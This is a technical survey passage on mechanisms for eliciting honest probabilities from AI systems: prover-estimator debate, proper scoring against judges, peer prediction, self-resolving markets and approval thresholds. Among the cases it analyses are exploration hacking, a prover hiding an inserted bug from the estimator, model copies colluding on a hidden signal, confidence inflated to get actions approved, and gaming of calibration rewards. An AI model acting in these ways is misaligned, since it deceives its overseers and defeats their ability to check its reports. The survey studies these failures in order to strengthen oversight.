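Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers use the prover's average payoff as a check on training. If the prover can't find stable arguments that it understands, its payoff should fall below a known threshold. This check assumes that the estimator has learned to play well, since a weak estimator would also let a dishonest prover earn a high payoff.

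### An estimator that nobody can build

The soundness proof shows that a suitable estimator exists. It starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. The next step is to search for a test that the prover could run to distinguish answers sampled from the estimator from the correct answers. If such a test exists, the probabilities are adjusted to reduce the difference, and the search is repeated. A standard result about online gradient descent, which makes small corrections against a changing objective, limits how many corrections are needed until no such test exists.

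Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because each correction uses the right answers to the subclaims, and a debate would be unnecessary if those were available. But the finished estimator doesn't need those answers. It is a circuit of limited size that can consult the prover's strategy at each step, so in this sense it needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

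The meaning of "moderately" depends on the number of subclaims in each split, q. The limit on the circuit's size grows with 2^(3q), because the construction tracks the probability of every combination of answers. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. Splitting a large AND into pairs over many levels keeps this factor small, but it doesn't make the whole argument less sensitive, as with the halved proof of 1,024 steps.

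The limit is an upper bound, so a neural network might represent a good estimator far more compactly. The 2025 version left open whether any estimator must be large. In the discussion of the forum post, Pfau asked Barnes whether she doubted the result because a proof that small circuits exist was too weak to matter in practice. That doubt is reasonable for training, because the proof corrects the estimator using answers to all the subclaims, while a training run provides only one path through the tree and one verdict at its end.

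### The error in the 2025 theorem

The theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each one a probability that could depend on the truth values already drawn. An argument counted as stable if changing each of these conditional probabilities by less than ε changed the parent's probability by less than ρε, with ρ below 1.

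The AND of ten shows why this is the wrong quantity to limit. An estimator that thinks exactly one subclaim is false gives the first a probability of 0.9, the second 8/9 if the first is true, and so on, until it gives the tenth 0 if the first nine are true. If all ten are in fact true, none of the overall, or marginal, probabilities is wrong by more than 0.1, but the last conditional probability is wrong by 1. A condition that covers only estimators with small errors in their conditional probabilities therefore excludes this one, although a sensible estimator would respond to an obfuscated argument in this way.

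Conditional probabilities also let a prover gain without knowing which subclaim is false. Suppose one of the ten subclaims is false, neither AI knows which, and the random source draws "true" for the first nine. The estimator's conditional probability for the tenth is then 0, although the tenth is true nine times in ten. The prover can say that 0 is too low and expect to gain 0.9. With marginal probabilities, the estimator reports 0.9 for the tenth whatever the source draws, so the prover expects to gain nothing.

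The July 2026 version therefore states stability in terms of marginal probabilities. This repairs the theorem but makes stability harder to achieve. Small conditional errors behave almost independently, so a majority vote can shrink them. With marginal probabilities, however, an estimator can assign probability ε to one scenario in which many answers are wrong at once. So ρ is at least 1 whenever wrong answers can change the result, and the estimator's error can shrink by a factor of ρ at each level down to the leaf.

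The correction also weakened the numerical bounds. The 2025 version had claimed a correct answer with probability above 1 − 4ε and an estimator whose size grew with 2^(2q). For ten subclaims, that factor is about a million, compared with about a billion in the corrected version.

### A prover that knows where the flaw is

A forum commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the worked example, the prover can falsely say that the main claim is true, pick the false subclaim, and say the estimator's probability of 0.9 is too high. It gains 0.9, nine times what an honest prover gains when all ten subclaims are true. The prover benefits from exposing a flaw in its own argument because step 5 rewards it for errors in the estimator's probabilities, not for defending the original answer.

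Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two AIs have the same heuristics. In the theorem, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy, so it can work out in advance which subclaim the prover would attack. In practice, developers could use the same model for both roles and let the estimator read the prover's reasoning or context. Irving thinks this should prevent the prover from hiding things from the estimator, but he accepts that the argument fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

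This assumption may not hold even when the prover and estimator are copies of the same model. They start with the same abilities, but a prover that wrote a patch may know about a bug that it inserted. If its written reasoning leaves out its plan to insert the bug, reading that reasoning won't give the estimator the same information. The developers would need evidence about what the prover knows, and neither the payoff nor the judge's verdict provides it.

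### Claims the prover knows but can't explain

The prover also has to know the answers to its own subclaims. Irving said that without this condition, it would be too easy to make arguments look stable. Mathematicians can encode a computation as a polynomial and spread information about it over a huge number of values. These values provide plenty of independent evidence, so the encoded argument can be stable. But the prover may have no feasible way to compute them, and then it can't tell where the estimator is wrong.

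Some true claims may not have an argument of the right kind. Barnes gave the example of unsupervised translation, which she credits to Christiano. A model may learn from a large body of text what a sentence means without being able to give a short argument for its translation. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, raise a similar worry about AI research, where good judgement can come from having seen many examples. Turning such knowledge into deductive steps might require enormous trees.

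Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen them as a problem of completeness. An overseer can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw, but this also means rejecting many honest arguments. She hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where the debaters would quickly know which branch contained a flaw, if there were one. An overseer could then trust a long proof about prime numbers, because mathematicians can usually tell whether a proposed lemma is right.

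Pfau thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find the result significant, perhaps because they hadn't realised that the problem affects only completeness. The worked example supports both of them. The protocol distinguishes an honest AND of ten claims from an obfuscated one, since the honest prover gains 0.1 and the obfuscating prover gains nothing. But for an AND of a thousand claims, the honest prover's guaranteed gain falls to 0.001, and the protocol can't use the fact that the prover would have spotted a false step at once.

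Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about a judge with systematic biases, which the theorems don't address because they treat the judge's answers as correct.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium, so an overseer relying on the theorem must argue that training has reached one. Buhl and colleagues examine this step in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They need an equilibrium between policies, meaning the models' general ways of playing, rather than between the moves in a single debate.

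Buhl and colleagues divide the argument into parts that need different kinds of evidence. A proof can show that an efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists. Training curves can show that further training brings little improvement, so that neither model gains from small changes. Showing that neither could gain from a large change is much harder. A computer can quickly find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but Buhl and colleagues call this weak evidence because debate between language models isn't such a game. Gradient descent might take far too long to reach an equilibrium, or might settle somewhere else.

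Buhl and colleagues consider the main danger to be exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. An estimator might never use certain good objections so that people don't learn about them. The prover's false answers would then keep earning rewards, and the training curves would still flatten out. They admit that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator probably wasn't missing much. However, an estimator that is still holding back would produce the same result.

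Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a more basic reason for caution, which is that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. In their model, two debaters face a series of questions and have to learn from the verdicts what the judge accepts. They construct cases where opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters make only a limited number of mistakes. Opposition can therefore make it harder to learn what the judge accepts, even though a judge might want opponents because they expose each other's errors.

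Wrong verdicts make learning even harder. In some cases, debaters make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes can stay close to k over a long run. These results are about debates with yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't show that prover-estimator training will fail, but they do show that a proof about the game's equilibrium can't establish whether training will succeed. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* describes the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning.

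### A guarantee that depends on the opponent

The order of play in the Stackelberg equilibrium matters because the proof constructs the estimator only after the prover has fixed its strategy. For each dishonest prover there is an estimator that can counter it, but different provers may require different estimators. Li and colleagues consider this guarantee much weaker than the dominant-strategy guarantee of their own protocol.

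Suppose the estimator has learned to report 0.76 for long functions and 0.97 for short ones. The prover then starts putting its bugs in short functions, so that only 76 per cent of short functions are correct. The prover can then call 0.97 too high and expect to gain 0.21 per challenge until the estimator adapts. Developers would have to let the estimator adapt after each change in the prover, and keep training it after deployment. Li and colleagues' sampling rule wouldn't need to change, because it doesn't depend on where the prover tends to hide its errors. They expect dominant strategies to be more stable and easier to reach in training, though their argument is theoretical.

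This guarantee also holds only on average across questions, unlike Li and colleagues' guarantee. A prover that answers 95 per cent of questions correctly satisfies the bound for ε = 0.01 even if the other 5 per cent are those where a wrong answer does the most damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their safety case to settings where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

Both protocols cover the same class of stable problems, and in both the AI defending the main answer must commit to "true" or "false", so only the estimator can express doubt. The protocol without probability estimates gives the stronger guarantee if an overseer needs only a correct main answer. An overseer who wants calibrated probabilities for the subclaims can't rely on either protocol and would have to add a proper scoring rule.

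## Scoring against a judge, against peers or against data

A strictly proper rule elicits an AI's probability for whatever event settles the score. For many subclaims that event can't be the truth, because nobody observes it. The overseer then has to settle the score on something else, such as a judge's verdict, other AIs' reports or the implications of a body of data. (Coherence checks need no outcome, but an invented distribution can pass them.)

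### When a verdict stands in for the truth

Suppose an AI is 95 per cent sure that a leaf is false but 80 per cent sure that the judge will call it true, perhaps because the leaf is about a library call and the judge will rely on documentation that the AI knows is out of date. If the Brier penalty is based on the judge's verdict, the AI's expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.72 for reporting 0.05. If the penalty were based on the truth, the expected penalties would be 0.61 and 0.05. Scoring against the judge therefore gives the AI an incentive to report 0.8 when it believes the probability is 0.05.

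An overseer can correct for random errors with a known rate. If the judge gets one in ten true claims and one in ten false claims wrong, an AI with belief q reports 0.1 + 0.8q, and the overseer can solve for q. But applying this correction to the report of 0.8 gives 0.875, which is even further from the AI's belief of 0.05. The correction fails because the AI, unlike the overseer, knows which claims will mislead the judge.

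A slower, more reliable check on a random tenth of the leaves would help, provided the overseer scores only those leaves, because the AI's best report is then close to 0.05. If the overseer also scores the other leaves by the quick verdict, the best report rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725.

Training on verdicts creates the same problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it responds optimally to any change in its environment. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the answers the evaluator would believe.

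Even perfect feedback during training doesn't remove the risk that an agent learns to predict the judge's label instead of the truth. Suppose an engineer labels every code snippet correctly during training. An agent that predicts correctness and one that predicts the engineer's label get the same reward. Their predictions differ only later, on code with bugs the engineer can't see. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce either agent if it doesn't favor some agents over others that do equally well on the training data. The proof doesn't rule out methods that do favor some of them, for example by using evidence from inside the model.

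Judges' errors may also become more common in the cases that matter. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier oversight experiments in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

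### A biased judge and a prover that chooses the words

In a tree of claims, the AI that writes the subclaims can aim them at the judge's weaknesses. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner imagined people who rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. These ratings contradict each other, so the prover can catch an estimator that tries to predict them either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent.

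Suppose the main claim is "the new version is at least as fast as the old one", and the judge calls 90 per cent of favourably worded leaves true regardless of the facts. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0.9. The prover says this is too high and offers a single leaf, "the old version is faster", which would make the main claim false if true.

If the estimator gives the leaf 0.9 to match the judge, it implies a probability of 0.1 for the main claim, which differs from its first report by 0.8. If it gives the leaf 0.1 to stay consistent, the prover says 0.1 is too low and expects to gain 0.8 from the verdict. With the stakes used earlier for the claim with ten subclaims (0.05 for consistency and 1 for the verdict), the prover gains at least 0.04.

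The estimator's safest first report is 0.5, but the prover can still gain 0.02 by choosing a favourable wording for either side, whether the main claim is true or false. This gain is eight times the starting reward for a correct answer. The starting reward no longer favours the correct answer, because a random draw at 0.5 matches "true" and "false" equally often.

Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation, in which people would examine every branch. Safety requires that the full computation be safe even when slightly altered, and that training on debates produce something close to it. Systematic bias can break the first requirement whether or not the second is met. He called this a big issue and gave the example of automated safety research, where organisations plan to use scalable oversight and people tend to be optimistic about new schemes.

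Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The debater attacking a claim chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and may replace the judge's answers to them. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the defender can win only with an argument that holds under any such set of errors.

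This could protect against a judge who misunderstands one library. It wouldn't help much with Steiner's judge, who may be wrong about a large share of all questions. If ε were that large, the attacker could defeat many sound arguments too.

The share also depends on which questions the overseer counts. A topic might make up 1 per cent of the questions people normally face but nearly all the leaves that trained debaters choose. A judge who is always wrong on that topic would satisfy the assumption for ordinary questions but be wrong on almost every leaf.

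A commenter pointed out the opposite danger, using the question of whether a particular computer program ever halts. Answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so an attacker who knows the question in advance could replace every one of them. Another comment suggested estimating ε by having larger teams of experts recheck some answers. A second option in that comment was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, which bases the limit on usefulness rather than on how often people err.

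### Paying reports for predicting other reports

Peer prediction replaces the judge with other participants. It pays a report for how well it helps to predict theirs, on the theory that someone who has examined a claim honestly has learned something about what others will find. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version with a source, a target and an expert. The source and target answer the same question. The expert, which can be a much weaker model, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source receives

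ln P(target's answer given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

Participants take turns as source and target. The expert receives the sum of the two log probabilities, so its best predictions are honest ones.

For example, suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each participant judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two honest answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The source earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if they agree and loses 0.45 if they don't.

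| What the two participants do | Source's expected score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.066 |
| The source always says "true"; the target and expert are honest | −0.069 |
| The source says the opposite of what it thinks; the target and expert are honest | −0.205 |
| Both always say "true", and the expert knows | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they think, and the expert knows | 0.066 |
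| Both report a shared coin flip, and the expert knows the scheme but can't see the coin | 0.693 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. But reversing every answer, as in the fifth row, gives the same score because it preserves all the information in the answers. Always saying "true" is also an equilibrium, although it scores zero.

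The coin flip scores over ten times as high as honesty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which considers only strategies that transform a participant's own answer. The theorem doesn't cover AIs that can coordinate on a hidden signal, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an unsolved problem.

A second theorem allows the participants' priors to differ. If everyone's prior comes from the same population and the differences are bounded, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. For example, suppose there are two possible answers and the probability ratios that the theorem limits are at most about 2.7. The bound then requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

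### When the peers are copies of one model

The example above assumed independent errors, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes. If both participants are still right 80 per cent of the time but always agree, the expected score rises from 0.066 to 0.693, although neither has become more accurate.

A copy that notices a mistake it shares with its sibling may lower its score by pointing it out, just as it might by contradicting a mistaken judge. Suppose the copy is 95 per cent sure that a claim is false and 80 per cent sure that its sibling will say "true". If the expert still expects the copies' errors to be independent, saying "true" scores 0.16 on average, while saying "false" scores −0.30.

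Longer answers can reduce this problem. If the copy explains that the claim is false but looks true because the documentation is out of date, the expert can use that explanation to predict the sibling's error. Qiu and colleagues also observe that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

### Peer prediction on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy. In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller.

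The researchers first made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a language model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

In separate tests, small experts were often better at detecting deception than large ones. Language models acting as judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends on the source's answer to predict the target's, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than those of a strong expert, which can predict the target's answer unaided.

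The scores are less reliable as a measure of correctness. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, they correlated at 0.19 with whether an answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a judge of that size. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. When the researchers averaged scores by subject area, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, but good results on those questions may not carry over to claims nobody can check.

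The number of deceptive participants also affected the scores. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. If the others' answers stayed fixed, a participant generally scored higher with this smaller expert by being honest, however many of the others were deceptive.

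These results show that peer prediction can expose a model instructed to lie about questions that other models in its family can answer. Qiu and colleagues found similar trends with models from different families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. A sincere error shared by all the models is the harder case for a claim tree, and these tests of deception don't isolate it.

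### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Peer prediction can also elicit probabilities, but simply rewarding a forecaster for agreeing with a peer distorts the probabilities it reports. In the example with independent errors, a participant whose evidence favours the claim believes it with probability 0.8. It expects its peer to believe 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 otherwise, an average of 0.61. If the reward is a proper score against the peer's forecast, and the peer can't see the participant's report, the participant does best by reporting 0.61 instead of 0.8.

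Letting the peer see the report creates a different problem, which is that the forecaster can sometimes score higher by lying. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and a forecaster's evidence raises this to 0.5. The opposite evidence would have lowered it to 0.06, and the forecaster can pretend to have seen that evidence by reporting 0.06. Under a log score averaged over the peer's forecast, the honest report scores −0.69. If the peer has only one further piece of evidence of the same quality, the lie moves the peer's average forecast to 0.11 and scores −0.36. The lie scores higher because it makes both forecasts more confident, even though they agree less closely.

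More evidence for the peer makes it harder to mislead. With two further pieces the lie still pays, but with three it earns −0.78 and honesty is better. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this principle:

1. Forecasters report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports.
2. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability.
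3. The last forecast, r, replaces the outcome. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from p₀ to p receives r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little evidence arrived after their reports.

If the market closes with probability 0.1 after each report and the last three forecasters receive the flat fee, each forecaster has a 73 per cent chance of being scored on its report.

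Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if the forecasters are rational and share a prior, every signal carries some minimum amount of information, and the signals are independent once the truth is fixed. The earlier market in which Alice and Bob knew about different subclaims breaks the last condition. Copies of a model with the same blind spot also break it, since later copies add no new evidence. Everyone repeating the previous forecast is also an equilibrium, although it earns them nothing from the scoring rule.

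*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes this design as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market. It expresses more doubt about ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, and compares them to a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were late, and the market had predicted 75 per cent of them correctly. But the traders had expected their bets to settle on real outcomes, so the result is not evidence that such markets work.

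### A predictor trained on who asserted what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI to explain a fixed body of data, with no reward for how people receive its answers. It develops the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed as a safer alternative to AI agents.

Measurements, proofs and computed results enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as "source S asserted X". For each assertion, the model must treat "X is true" as an unobserved variable that could explain it. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and the data. An overseer could then ask for the probability that X is true, rather than the probability that someone would say X.

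For instance, suppose three web pages say that a library call is safe to use in parallel programs. The prior probability that it is safe is 0.5, and each page is right 80 per cent of the time. If the pages' errors are independent, the posterior is 0.985. If all three copied the same source, the posterior is 0.8. A good predictor would use the sources' wording, dates and track records elsewhere to work out which case is more likely.

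Assertions alone can't determine the meaning of "true", however. If pages are right 80 per cent of the time, the same assertions are equally likely in a world where every claim has the opposite truth value and pages are right 20 per cent of the time. Peer prediction can't detect this reversal either. Bengio and colleagues expect measurements, proofs and logical connections between claims to rule out such interpretations, but treat this as an assumption to test.

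| What Bengio and colleagues prove | What the result depends on |
|---|---|
| Cases where the predictor is confident and the posterior isn't become vanishingly rare | The predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it receives in use |
| On observable statements that the data settle, the predictor's confident answers approach those of the posterior with unlimited data | Enough computation and informative data |
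| Swapping future outcomes that the prior treats alike doesn't change the posterior's answers | The definitions of the prior and the fixed data |
| The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities | Training doesn't greatly favour dangerous predictors; the paper argues that both quantities are small but doesn't prove it |

They also argue that the predictor can be useful for claims nobody can observe, such as what someone intends. "The posterior probability of X is below 0.1" is a definite mathematical statement even if X can never be checked. If the predictor reports 0.03 and is within 0.05 of the posterior, the statement is true. But the posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, and if every source repeats the same mistake, the predictor may assign it a high probability.

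Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Their theorem concerns training on an evaluator's feedback, which this proposal avoids, but a similar ambiguity remains because "X is true" and "a careful source would assert X" may fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved how to get a model to reveal what it knows, particularly when it can't put that knowledge into words.

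Their paper sets out requirements for turning raw text into labelled records but gives no finished algorithm. They suggest testing whether the predictor in any resulting system distinguishes facts from assertions and answers consistently across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests could expose a confused predictor. To find one that had consistently learned the wrong meaning of "true", testers would need claims that careful sources get wrong but that the testers know the truth about.

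## Rewards beyond the score, and what trained models do

A strictly proper scoring rule ensures honesty only if the AI has nothing else to gain from its reports. If a confident report also gets a patch merged or lets the AI act without review, the AI's total payoff is the score plus that benefit, and the sum is usually not proper.

### A bonus for confidence

Suppose the AI pays the Brier penalty but also earns a bonus of b times its report p, perhaps because people rate confident answers more highly. If its belief is q, its expected payoff is

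bp − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is b − 2(p − q), which is zero at p = q + b/2. With b = 0.1, an AI that believes the probability is 0.8 reports 0.85. The exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.0025 and raises its bonus by 0.005.

The overseer can make accuracy matter more by multiplying the penalty by β. The best report is then q + b/(2β), so β = 5 lowers it from 0.85 to 0.81. No finite β removes the distortion, because a small enough exaggeration always adds more to the bonus than to the expected penalty.

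Small distortions compound in a tree. Suppose a main claim is the AND of ten subclaims, and the AI believes each with probability 0.9 given the earlier ones. The main claim has probability 0.35. With the same bonus on each report, the AI states 0.95 for each subclaim, and the product is 0.60.

An overseer who knows b can correct for it by subtracting b/2 from each report. This doesn't work for beliefs above 0.95, which all produce a report of 1. Under the log score, the shift depends on the belief. The same bonus raises the report to 0.525 for a belief of 0.5 and to 0.815 for a belief of 0.8.

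### Experts with a stake in the decision

Craig Boutilier worked out a general remedy in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, then decides whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so has a reason to predict rain.

Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The gain and the deduction cancel, leaving only the score. He proves that every proper scheme in this setting has this form. The mayor only has to promise to make this deduction for whichever decision follows, and doesn't have to announce the decision rule beforehand.

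In the running example, suppose the overseer merges the patch if the AI reports at least 0.9, and a merge is worth 0.05 to the AI. The AI believes the patch is safe with probability 0.72. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.032 to its expected Brier penalty, which is less than the 0.05 it gets from the merge, so it gains by lying. If the overseer deducts 0.05 after every merge, the AI does best to report 0.72. This works only if the overseer can score the forecast whether or not the patch is merged.

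The overseer also has to know how much the AI values the merge. If the overseer knows this only to within a range of width δ, and always deducts the lowest value in the range, the AI can gain at most δ by lying. Under the Brier penalty, its report can then differ from its belief by up to √δ. A range of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.1, and cutting the gap to 0.01 requires a range of 0.0001. The harm to decisions is smaller than these gaps suggest, because the AI is most tempted to lie when its belief is near the threshold, where the overseer is almost indifferent between merging and not merging.

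A developer knows the size of a bonus they wrote into the training reward, but nobody can look up how much a merge is worth to a model that acquired its own goal in training.

### Approval thresholds

Two 2026 papers apply this theory to AI oversight. In *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, Lovén (2026) considers an AI that reports how good its private information is. Honesty is a dominant strategy in this setting, and the loss from a small misreport grows with the square of its size. The result assumes that the score is the AI's only payoff, and the paper does not cover other incentives.

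Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an AI that reports the probability that an action will succeed. The AI receives a strictly proper score for its report, but the same report also determines its chance of getting approval to act, which it values. The overseer chooses only the approval rule and can't change the score or charge for approval.

Their impossibility result builds on Boutilier's work and on Othman and Sandholm's. If the chance of approval isn't a straight-line function of the report, and it changes with the report at the beliefs of a substantial share of AIs, then honest reporting can't maximise the payoff of almost every AI. Lovén and Tarkoma add that the overseer's best rule creates this problem. The overseer wants to approve every action above some break-even probability and none below it. A straight-line rule can't do this, because it raises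 the chance of approval gradually across all beliefs. The best rule is therefore never a straight line, as long as the AI doesn't value approval too highly.

The overseer can still make the right decisions by allowing for the exaggeration. Suppose an action is worth approving if its probability of success is above 0.4, and the AI values approval as much as a 0.09 reduction in its Brier penalty. The AI will then exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval, since exaggerating by 0.3 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to its expected penalty. The overseer should therefore set the threshold for the reported probability at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

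| AI's belief | Report if the threshold is 0.4 | Report if the threshold is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, rejected | 0.05, rejected |
| 0.2 | 0.4, approved | 0.2, rejected |
| 0.5 | 0.5, approved | 0.7, approved |
| 0.8 | 0.8, approved | 0.8, approved |

With the threshold at 0.7, the overseer approves exactly the right actions, however common each belief is. The same method works for any strictly proper score, though the threshold differs. It also works if approval is gradual. In this example, the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.55 to certainty at 0.7. A gentler slope causes some wrong decisions, but the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so a slope that is slightly too gentle does little harm.

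The threshold doesn't restore honesty, because the AI reports 0.7 for every belief between 0.4 and 0.7, and no formula can recover the belief from that report. This is harmless if the overseer only wants to approve or reject, but it matters if the overseer uses the number in another calculation, as in a claim tree. If the AI believes three independent subclaims with probability 0.45 each and reports 0.7 for each, the overseer computes a probability of 0.34 that all three are true, instead of 0.09.

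The right threshold also depends on how much the AI's training leads it to value approval relative to accuracy. If approval is really worth 0.16, the AI will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and a threshold of 0.7 lets through actions with a success probability of just over 0.3. If approval is worth more than 0.36, even an AI at the break-even point of 0.4 would gain by claiming certainty, so no fixed threshold separates good actions from bad ones. The overseer can then approve only reports of 1, and only some of the time. If approval is worth 0.72, approving half of these reports reduces its expected value to 0.36, so again the AI gains by reporting 1 only when its belief is above 0.4.

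Boutilier's deduction would make the reports honest. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that honesty requires a deduction exactly equal to the value of approval, but that this deduction wouldn't improve approval decisions when a suitable threshold exists. They doubt that an overseer could impose it on an AI that has no budget and whose training has already fixed its rewards.

### How people respond to a proper rule

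These results assume that the agent finds its best report. People often don't, even when a proper score is their only incentive. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, a quadratic version of the fixed-prize lottery used for agents that dislike risk.

The experimenters told participants the probability of an event and asked them to report it, so the experimenters could tell whether each report was honest. When participants were fully told how the payment worked, more than 40 per cent of reports were false, and only about 15 per cent of participants were honest throughout. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. Participants were more honest when the experimenters withheld the numbers describing the payment. In a separate test, participants chose among the lotteries that the payment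 rule offers, without stating a belief, and most didn't choose the one with the best chance of winning the prize.

Reporting a probability closer to 0.5 may look attractive even when it lowers the chance of winning. Suppose an event has probability 0.2 and a participant's chance of winning is one minus the Brier penalty. Reporting 0.3 instead of 0.2 lowers that chance from 96 to 91 per cent if the event doesn't happen, and raises it from 36 to 51 per cent if it does. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, but the event is unlikely enough that the overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 per cent.

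The experiment shows that proving that a scoring rule is proper can't replace testing what agents report. Such a test is easiest when the experimenter already knows the right probability. The experiment doesn't predict how an AI will behave, since reinforcement learning adjusts a model over many thousands of scored answers.

### Rewarding correct answers and calibrated confidence

A model that chooses its own answers can exploit a reward that depends only on calibration. If it has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem, making a real attempt and honestly stating 50 per cent confidence gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If it writes nonsense and states zero confidence, it has no penalty. This resembles padding a tree with easy claims, except that the model makes the claim "my answer is correct" easy to judge by ensuring that it is false.

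*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states an answer and a confidence c, and earns 1 if the answer is correct, minus the Brier penalty on c. The reward for correctness doesn't depend on c, so the best confidence for an answer with probability p of being correct is p. This is the same formula as Othman and Sandholm's rule for choosing between patches, so the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly is again p². That increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that the argument also works for other bounded proper scores, if they are suitably scaled.

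The incentive to improve is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward by 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the expected reward by 0.17. Under a reward for correctness alone, either improvement would add 0.1.

### Combined rewards that a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which combined rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The scheme gives no reason to answer badly or misstate confidence if and only if

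f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0.

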